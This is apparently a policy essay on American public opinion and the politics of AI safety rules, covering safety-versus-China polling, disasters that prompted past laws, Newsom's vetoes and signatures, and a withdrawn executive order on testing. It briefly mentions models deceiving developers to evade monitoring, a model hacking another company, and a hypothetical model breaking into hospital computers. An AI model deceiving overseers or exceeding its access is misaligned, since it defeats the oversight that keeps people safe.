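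A less careful test, however, suggests that the argument can persuade a minority of Americans. The New Majority Project, a conservative American polling group, asked Americans how fast the country should develop AI, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The second time, 33 per cent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, an increase of 14 per cent (presumably percentage points). People who hear an argument and then get the same question again may guess what answer the pollster wants, and the poll had no control group to correct for this.

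*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) uses a conjoint experiment, which makes it harder for participants to guess the desired answer. Researchers show people pairs of proposals whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer. Each choice involves several features, but over thousands of choices the researchers can work out how much each one matters.

The experiment, run in December 2025, had 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked at either the national or international level.

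Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps on who should regulate and at what level. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety, although the United States is one of the two countries said to be racing. In China the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, which may reflect a sense of rivalry.

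None of the proposals mentioned a lead over China, so the experiment tests the choice between safety and innovation but not the China argument. It also found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than others did. This could matter for legislation because legislators and the people who brief them mostly come from that group.

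### What voters would give up for safety

Most Americans want the U.S. to lead in AI when a poll asks only about leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of leading at six or more out of ten. RAND took this as agreement with the White House that America has to win the race. But the question didn't mention any trade-off, and respondents who gave leadership ten out of ten might have given safety the same.

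Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used a different scale, found less enthusiasm. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important (54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats). Thirty-six per cent thought China was ahead and only 12 per cent the United States, although American developers lead in tests of the best models. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe that China was ahead (43 per cent against 30) but cared less about leading, so believing that America has fallen behind evidently doesn't make people demand speed.

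Pollsters have to make voters choose to learn how much they care about the lead over China. Vigers and Lall describe a Gallup survey that set safety rules against faster development in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research gave 2,702 registered voters a harder choice, between stricter rules and the lead over China, which Swartz (2026) describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and a rapid one that would keep the country ahead of China and others, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Politico ran one poll in May 2026 and another that September, which Goddard (2026) summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. The last poll in the table comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The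 Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | What safety might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Adults | Slower development | 80 per cent for keeping rules, 9 for speed |
| Fox News, in Balara | Registered voters | Less rapid progress against countries like China | About 80 per cent for care, 20 for speed |
| Change Research, in Swartz | Registered voters | Possibly the lead over China | A majority for stricter rules |
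| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters who do not identify with his MAGA movement | Faster Chinese development | 54 per cent for safety |
| Politico, May 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | Faster Chinese development | 42 per cent for safety, 42 for speed |
| Politico, September 2026, in Goddard | Americans | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Split |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Slower development | 86 per cent for independent safety standards, 9 against |

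Support for safety is overwhelming if it means delay, but much weaker if it means falling behind. Part of the drop is due to the sample, since the May figures cover only Trump voters. But the September poll was not limited to them, and its respondents still split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

The Change Research and September polls covered different policies, which could explain their apparently contradictory results. A voter could accept strict rules that might end America's lead, yet reject a deliberate slowdown. The China argument may therefore persuade more people against a pause than against audits or safety plans, a difference that the size of the American lead would roughly justify.

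Wording explains other differences too. Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain" or reduce safety rules, which made such rules sound like the status quo, although few federal rules for frontier models existed. In the Fox poll, hardly anyone would want to call themselves careless, and Fox did not tell respondents that caution would give China the lead. Politico's May question included a drawback for each option: faster Chinese development if safety came first, and fewer safeguards if speed did.

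Most respondents to the Gallup poll wanted America both to lead in AI and to have rules for it. Seventy-nine per cent said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent would keep the rules even if they slowed development, so at least 59 per cent must have given both answers. In March 2025, Change Research also found that majorities favoured both stricter rules at home and efforts to slow China's AI.

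### How fast is too fast, and who is asking?

Recent polls on the pace of AI also show public support for caution. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults surveyed in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. The share who said too fast was 71 per cent in a May Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and half in a September survey of 1,502 registered voters described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Because different pollsters surveyed different groups, these figures do not show that the share fell between May and September.

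In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Warnings about rogue AI agents preceded the poll and may have raised those numbers.

Several polls had sponsors with something to gain. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities in both parties support mandatory safety standards, and the institute uses its surveys to inform AI policy. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who fear that AI will take their jobs. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had the opposite leaning. Eric Schmidt founded it, and it exists to strengthen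 America against rivals such as China. Because Gallup and Fox also found large majorities in favor of caution, a sponsor's influence can't explain the general result, though it can easily shift a figure by several points.

Republicans and Democrats differ mainly in how strongly they hold these views. Labow reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The parties largely agreed that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers, but they differed on competition with other countries. In a Fox poll from May 2026, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The party gap was only six points on that question, which did not mention China.

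Tech Brew (2025) reported from Pew surveys that Republican voters were about 15 points more likely than Democrats in 2021 and 2023 to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but that by 2025 about half of each party did. The China argument appeals most to Trump's most loyal supporters, but even they were evenly divided when a Politico poll asked them to choose. Only 13 per cent of all Trump voters in that poll wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market.

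### Why popular rules stall

Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough. Yet Congress still has not passed a law on frontier AI.

Few of those voters chose a candidate for that reason. In the survey Gold described, AI ranked last among 13 issues voters said they cared about. The poll was for a new group that Alex Bores launched after losing his race for Congress. The group would have liked AI to rank higher, so the low ranking is more believable than if an opponent of regulation had paid for the poll.

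In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 84 per cent of likely voters surveyed that July named the economy, immigration, healthcare or threats to democracy as their top issue, and at most 16 per cent named AI or any other issue.

Other polls make AI look like a winning issue. In late September, 71 per cent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Both results can be true because a voter may like a candidate's position on AI and still vote for the opponent over immigration or taxes.

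A legislator who wants to keep a seat therefore has to consider how many people will change their vote. Suppose *f* is the share of voters who favour a rule and *p* is the fraction of them who will vote on that issue alone. Let *o* and *q* be the same figures for opponents. In a district with *N* voters, supporting the rule gains the legislator a net *N*(*fp* − *oq*) votes.

In a district of 300,000 voters where 75 per cent favour a rule and 15 per cent oppose it, a legislator who backs the rule gains 2,250 votes if one supporter in 100 votes on the issue, and loses 2,250 if one opponent in 20 does. The opponents cancel out a group five times their size because they care more. These fractions are invented, and no poll shows that ordinary opponents of AI rules feel so strongly. But companies can produce a similar effect without many voters of their own, since a super PAC can spend millions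 on advertising against one legislator, often about a different issue.

Supporters of safety rules could offset the companies' influence on legislators if they were as well organised. Most aren't, because each has little to gain from a campaign. Pollsters can find majority support for the rules, but legislators hear mainly from people who ask for a meeting.

The majority that favours regulation also disagrees about who should make the rules. In the December 2025 Fox poll, 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent preferred state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Politico found that 59 per cent of Trump voters and 51 per cent of Kamala Harris voters favoured federal rules, while about a quarter of each group preferred to leave the matter to the states. But MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 per cent backed a bipartisan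 agency in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey. People seem willing to approve of almost any sensible-sounding regulator a pollster suggests, so majority support for "regulation" may not become majority support for a particular bill.

Neither party has had a clear electoral reason to take up the issue. In the poll Labow described, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage a week later. A party that can't tell whether an issue would win it votes has little reason to fight its donors, or its own president, over it.

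Republican legislators who wanted rules risked a fight with the White House. Politico reports that the White House told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill, which included transparency requirements. In Congress, many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms, when they hoped to control the agenda and write a stronger law.

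## Did the lack of a large AI disaster weaken demand for safety rules?

Most Americans favour AI safety rules, but few choose a candidate because of them. A large disaster could change this within days. Commentators who blame the backlash against these rules on the lack of a disaster assume that frightened voters would have pushed the rules through despite the companies' money and the rivalry with China. Disasters in other industries have sometimes led voters to do this, but many changed little, and some safety laws passed without a disaster.

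### How a disaster leads to a law

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, as part of a theory of how issues reach a government's agenda. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems compete for officials' attention, experts and campaigners develop solutions, and politics shifts with elections, interest groups and the national mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, and advocates have a short time to attach their solution to the problem before attention moves on.

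Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even an official's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, gave the term a measurable definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) set out in *During Disaster*. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. An AI event could therefore qualify without hurting anyone, for example if a model broke into a hospital's computers during a test and officials and the public heard about it at almost the same time.

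Harm can lead to a law only if people notice it, and their attention doesn't depend only on the number of victims. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. Of the outbreaks they compared, only COVID-19 and SARS had a statistically significant effect on the number of mentions in both publications. SARS killed fewer than 800 people worldwide, while the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014 killed more than 11,000, nearly all of them in West Africa. Officials also have limited time and many competing demands, as Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, so even a serious problem may never reach the agenda.

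For a disaster to increase demand for safety rules, someone also has to take the blame. Companies and officials can avoid it by calling the event unforeseeable, which makes it look like bad luck. Avoiding blame would be easy after an AI disaster because the developer could blame the user, the user could blame the company that installed the model, and investigators might struggle to show what the model had contributed.

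Assigning blame for a disaster achieves little unless someone has a workable remedy and a majority to pass it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that disasters and industrial accidents can mobilise interest groups, which often try either to expand the issue or to contain it. In a later paper, Birkland argued that an event gives campaigners more effective arguments, but their opponents can campaign too. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but rarely change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the conflict, in which each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem and the solution.

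### Disasters that beat a powerful industry

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company, an American drug maker, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture without testing whether it was toxic. No federal law required a safety test. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The public could see who was to blame, and Congress had been considering a bill to strengthen drug regulation since 1933. In June 1938 it passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

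Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. Her story reached the newspapers in July 1962, when a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating drug prices, was in trouble in Congress. Congress passed a version of the bill that October, and its best-known provision required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The problem with thalidomide was safety, so the disaster helped pass a remedy for a largely different problem. An AI disaster could revive SB 1047 or another failed AI bill in the same way.

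Other disasters have led to regulation despite opposition from industries with a lot of money at stake. DeLeo and colleagues recount how the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and to new international standards for bank capital. Oil companies and banks lost despite the advantages that small groups with large stakes usually have in lobbying.

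COVID-19 had a weaker effect on prevention, at least in its first months. Between March and August 2020 Congress passed several pandemic laws, including one that authorised $2 trillion in aid. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws funded testing, care and economic relief but did not try to prevent another pandemic. They were writing while the pandemic was still spreading, and expected broader reforms to follow. Lawmakers could likewise respond to an AI disaster by paying for repairs and aid to victims without creating a new duty to test models. Research cited by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that repeated experience of the same problem is more likely to create one.

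### When did disasters lead to international agreements?

Countries have a harder time agreeing on a treaty than a legislature has passing a law, and severe events have had very different results.

| Event | Conditions at the time | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | An international nuclear agency existed, but no harm crossed a border | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
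| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The United Nations had a forum for talks, and industry had substitutes for the chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | The nuclear agency could draft treaties, and fallout had reached many countries | Two binding conventions within five months |
| WannaCry ransomware attack, 2017 | No international body had authority over such attacks | Very little |
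| COVID-19 pandemic | The World Health Organization lacked enforcement powers, and governments disputed the origin of the virus | An agreement in 2025 with no direct means of enforcement |

The two nuclear accidents differed most in who suffered. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths and exposed failings that American regulators could correct at home. Radiation from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet Union admitted that anything had happened. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites an estimate that the radiation would cause about 4,000 cancer deaths. The new conventions required countries to warn others about nuclear accidents and created a system for mutual assistance. Severity alone doesn't explain why countries adopted the conventions, because the Fukushima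 accident of 2011 received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl and led only to a non-binding action plan.

The ozone hole was a warning sign that had not yet caused a visible disaster. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers lobbied against restrictions for about a decade. By the time countries agreed on a treaty to limit chlorofluorocarbons, the chemical company DuPont had alternatives to sell and supported the limits. The case is evidence that a warning can prompt rules, and that companies resist rules less once they can make money under them.

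Chatham House examined the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 for lessons about a future AI crisis. It concluded that lasting international rules are most likely when the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for cooperation already exist. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but hardly any international reform followed. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and governments still blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

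An AI disaster would probably meet few of these conditions. No AI body has both the technical expertise and the standing to bring rival governments together as the nuclear agency did in 1986. If an accident affected only one country, its rival might see it as an opportunity. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could help, but it is much more limited than an agency that can draft a treaty. The historical record may also overstate how often disasters lead to new rules, since researchers seldom study forgotten ones.

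### Safety laws that came without a disaster

Anticipatory regulation means rules that governments adopt before the harm they want to prevent has occurred. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 comes close. It gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules. Aviation leaders had asked for federal rules because they thought commercial flying could not reach its potential until it became safer. The act also gave the industry practical help by making the government responsible for navigation aids.

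Aircraft crashes were common before 1926, and the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in September 1925, killing 14 people. President Calvin Coolidge then appointed a board to review aviation, whose recommendations included federal regulation of civil flying. The act is good evidence that a safety law can pass without a major public disaster, but weak evidence that one can pass when nobody has seen any harm.

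Airlines also had a stronger commercial reason to want rules than AI developers do. Passengers bear the risk of a crash and may avoid all airlines after one has an accident. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly not be the developer's customers, so a company gains fewer sales by proving that its model can't help with one. Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that some developers see an advantage in common rules, but most of the industry did not ask for them.

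Governments sometimes act on forecasts alone. Fehsenfeld (2021) cites research on ten pension reform decisions in four countries. In many of them, governments imposed immediate costs on voters to keep pensions stable in the long run. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the spread of bird flu in the 2000s led American officials to review their emergency organisation and the liability rules for vaccines, although the virus never caused a human pandemic. Officials could watch the number of cases rise, the kind of measure Kingdon called an "indicator". Test results for dangerous capabilities could serve as indicators for AI, though a model's score on a biology test is harder to interpret than a population's age or a count of infections.

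### Newsom's demand for evidence

Opponents of regulation can also use the lack of harm as an argument. Eric Schmidt did so in 2023 when he asked why governments should not wait until something bad happened. Newsom (2024) rejected that view in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, writing "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and calling for safety protocols and enforceable penalties. But he would not accept a law that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

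Newsom did not say what such a study would have to find before he would sign a bill like SB 1047, so its supporters had no clear standard to meet. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Newsom's message hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill would mainly have made developers adopt the kind of safety protocols that Newsom said were needed. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, which is as much a reason to widen the bill as to reject it.

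Governor Gavin Newsom signed many bills about AI harms that people had already experienced, but vetoed SB 1047, the most prominent bill about a catastrophe that had not happened. In his veto message, he wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI, and he listed deepfakes, misinformation and threats to privacy among the current risks that concerned the legislature. This is some of the best evidence that the lack of a disaster weakened the case for SB 1047. The comparison is imperfect, because the other bills probably cost the largest developers less and provoked less lobbying.

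Some evidence of danger was available before Newsom's veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots helped students without specialist training identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. However, the students might have found the same names with a search engine. The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto advised policymakers to make this kind of comparison by concentrating on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what older technologies already allow.

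Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom was working on the new analysis with Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law, in September, exactly a year after the veto. No AI disaster had happened in between. Expert advice and a bill with lower compliance costs were enough to get him to sign.

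### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by nearly 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the choice between acting early and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait, according to a passage that the California committee quotes, a sudden leap in capabilities "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

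Whether a government should wait for a clear warning before regulating depends on whether the warning would arrive in time. Suppose future models have a one in ten chance of doing $100 billion of damage, a safety rule costs $1 billion, and a rule written after a clear warning would prevent half the damage. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger never appears, but suffers the whole loss if the warning comes too late. If *q* is the chance that a real danger gives timely warning, the expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is 0.1 × [51*q* + 100(1 − *q*)], or 10 − 4.9*q*. If a rule adopted today would prevent a fraction *r* of the damage, the expected cost of acting now is 1 + 0.1 × 100(1 − *r*), or 11 − 10*r*. Acting now is therefore better when *r* is greater than 0.1 + 0.49*q*.

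| Chance of a timely warning | Expected cost of waiting | Damage that a rule adopted today must prevent to be the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $9.5 billion | More than 15 per cent |
| 50 per cent | $7.6 billion | More than 35 per cent |
| 90 per cent | $5.6 billion | More than 54 per cent |

With these invented figures, even a clumsy rule is worth adopting now if a warning is unlikely. If a warning is almost certain, waiting is better than adopting a rule now that would be no more effective than a later one. People who agree about the size of the danger can still disagree about when to regulate because they expect different chances of a warning.

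There could be little warning before AI systems become dangerous. Ortega accepted that publicly available systems did not appear to pose much danger in March 2025, but he observed that OpenAI's own ratings of its models' cyber and weapons risks had risen from low to medium in about seven months. By comparison, California took a year to go from vetoing one bill to signing a much weaker one.

Waiting also makes more sense if somebody is collecting the evidence. Ortega notes that incident rules in aviation and nuclear power cover near misses as well as actual harm. He proposes that AI developers report any event that weakens their case that a model is safe. SB 53 requires incident reports, but lawmakers narrowed several categories to events that cause actual harm. The category for losing control of a model covers only cases in which somebody dies or is injured. A separate category covers models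 that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured, but only if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk.

Much of the other evidence is inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and that independent auditors should have secure access to those details. California's lawmakers had removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents. Mandatory audits and near-miss reports would produce evidence, so anyone who sincerely wants rules to follow the evidence should accept them more readily than a ban on releasing models.

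### Can something that didn't change explain the backlash?

No large AI disaster had happened by either 2023 or 2025, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why governments changed course. It could still have mattered in combination with something that did change. Suppose a rule survives when demand for it exceeds resistance, and a disaster would add 4 points to demand. If demand stays at 5 while resistance rises from 3 to 7, the rule survives in 2023 and fails in 2025. Growing resistance explains the change, but a disaster in 2025 would have raised demand to 9 and saved the rule, so the rule also failed because there was no disaster. The laws that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the financial crisis make this explanation believable.

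A stronger version of the claim is that demand fell because people had heard frightening predictions and then no disaster happened. How much their fear should fall depends on how soon they had expected one. Someone might think there is a 50 per cent chance that current models are dangerous, and that dangerous models would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After two years without a disaster, that person should lower the chance that the models are dangerous to 20 per cent. If the yearly chance of disaster were only 2 per cent, it should fall only to 49 per cent. In either case, the two years are not good evidence about stronger models that nobody has built yet.

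Attention can also fade without any failed prediction. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 suddenly made AI's abilities obvious to the public and probably opened a policy window, even though it did little immediate harm. Chatham House notes that such windows close when attention shifts, interest groups regroup or a new crisis begins. The economist Anthony Downs described a similar cycle in 1972, in which people become alarmed about a problem and then lose interest as they realise what solving it would cost. If Downs's account fits AI, the cost of rules reduced demand for them more than the lack of a disaster did.

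If fear of AI had faded, fewer people would expect serious harm from it, especially among those who had expected it soonest. Public concern does not seem to have fallen much. Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50 per cent in 2025. The question covers every kind of worry about AI, from jobs to extinction, so fear of a catastrophe could have fallen while other worries grew. But the figures show no general loss of concern large enough to explain the backlash.

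Fear may have faded among officials instead. Kraus listed AI's growing record of success as one reason for the retreat, and Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing" suggests that he thought the warnings were exaggerated. But Vance was a Republican senator in 2023, not one of the leaders who had promised rules. Elections had replaced both Biden and Sunak by 2025, so much of the apparent change of mind came from new leaders taking office. France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, which was too early for two years without a disaster to have had much effect.

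If members of California's senate had been losing their fear of catastrophic AI, their support for safety bills should have dropped after 2024. In its first vote on each bill, the senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in 2024 and SB 53 by 37 to 0 in 2025. The comparison is weak because SB 53 was much milder, but it doesn't support the idea that legislators had stopped caring. Researchers could test this more directly by searching the speeches of politicians who served throughout 2023–2025 for references to warnings that had not come true.

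## What did governments do when harms and dangerous capabilities appeared?

AI had caused no large disaster by the end of 2026, but families had blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers, people had used image generators to make fake nudes of classmates, and developers had built models with alarming hacking abilities. American laws to protect individuals took more than a year to pass, and they bind every company that offers the product they regulate. Responses to dangerous capabilities came much faster, but they were voluntary, applied to one developer, or were bills that had not passed.

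| Event | Response | Time between them | What the response covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of girls at a Texas school, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months | Publishing sexual images without consent, and removing them from websites |
| Death of a Florida boy who had used a companion chatbot, February 2024 | New York's companion law, May 2025 | 15 months | Conversations about suicide, and reminders that the companion is a machine |
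| Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, April 2026 | Federal order, June 2026 | About two months | Voluntary government access to models with strong hacking abilities |
| Reported gap in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Export-control directive, 12 June | Days | Two models from one company |
| OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked another company, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Two days | Nothing yet, because it is only a bill |

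### Chatbots and children

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida took his own life after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI because their son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death. Parents testified at a Senate hearing that September. The same month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven technology companies to explain how they kept AI companions safe.

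New York had already passed a law in May 2025, as part of its state budget, requiring companies that offer AI companions to direct users who talk about suicide to crisis services and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California's legislature passed two AI companion bills in September. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the fight over them.

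The stricter bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-harm. The milder one, SB 243, required a notice to users who might mistake the chatbot for a person, a protocol for conversations about suicide, and reasonable measures against sexual conduct with minors. Trade associations initially opposed both bills. Several backed SB 243 after lawmakers dropped its outside audits and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and California's association of paediatricians withdrew their support for SB 243 because of those changes.

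Four industry groups that worked on the bills reported spending just under $500,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, about five times as much as two of the main advocacy groups on the other side, though the totals include work on other bills. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, also paid for advertisements warning that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms". None of the industry arguments that Lima-Strong describes involved China. The companies evidently chose their arguments to fit the bill, and it is hard to argue that limiting children's chatbots would help China.

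On 13 October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he thought was so broad that it could end up keeping minors off chatbots altogether. Together with his decisions on the two frontier bills, these decisions provide a rough test of whether victims or costs mattered more.

| | Milder bill | Stricter bill |
|---|---|---|
| Families had already reported harm | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
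| The harm was still a forecast | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 even though there were identifiable victims, and signed SB 53 even though there were none. In these four cases, the burden on companies predicts the result and the presence of victims does not, which weakens the case that SB 1047 failed because there had been no disaster. However, four decisions by one governor are a small sample, and AB 1064 may have had real drafting faults. Victims probably did help the bills reach his desk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said the outcry had helped it win votes from both parties.

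### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a high school student in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. One girl's mother spent months trying to get the images deleted. Senator Ted Cruz, whose office eventually helped get them removed, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

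The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the act gave them a year to prepare. Meta supported the act. Civil liberties groups objected that people could abuse the removal process to censor lawful material, but they had little effect on the vote.

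A second scandal followed around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. Within weeks the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share such images. The Senate could move quickly because it had already passed the bill in 2024, when the House did not act on it.

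Neither measure requires developers of image models to test them or withhold them from release. The people who make and share the pictures bear the main legal risk, and websites that already delete illegal material do the work of removing them. The Take It Down Act therefore placed little burden on the companies best able to fight it.

Cruz backed both the Take It Down Act and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which he was pushing in mid-2025, within weeks of the Act becoming law. His party, his donors and his fear of China were the same in both fights, but the subject was different. A law against fake nudes costs AI developers little, has no bearing on the race with China and protects victims whom a senator can meet. The comparison therefore fits all three of the usual explanations and doesn't show which matters most.

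Rules on catastrophic risk stalled mainly in Congress. California and New York passed theirs, though in weakened form, in the same year as the companion laws.

### Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. The model had hurt nobody, but it led the Trump administration, which had scrapped Biden's reporting rules, to spend weeks drafting an order on testing frontier models.

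Officials disagreed about what to do. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that the Commerce Department, which already tested AI models with the companies' consent, and the intelligence agencies fought over which should do the testing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. The resulting draft order was much milder. It asked developers to submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 90 days before release.

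Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign the AI executive order on Thursday 21 May, and some were already travelling when he called off the signing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that the three had persuaded the White House to drop the plan and had found allies on the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but three news organisations agree on the names.

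Accounts of Trump's motive differ. Publicly, he cited the US lead over China and said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. One of the people who spoke to Axios said that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks had earlier indicated that he would not oppose the order, but he reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later president could easily make the testing compulsory.

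Both the companies and Trump's own movement were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary tests. Days earlier, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had signed a letter urging the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release, which went further than the draft. The opponents won that week because they could reach the president directly and he was already inclined to agree with them.

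### The June order

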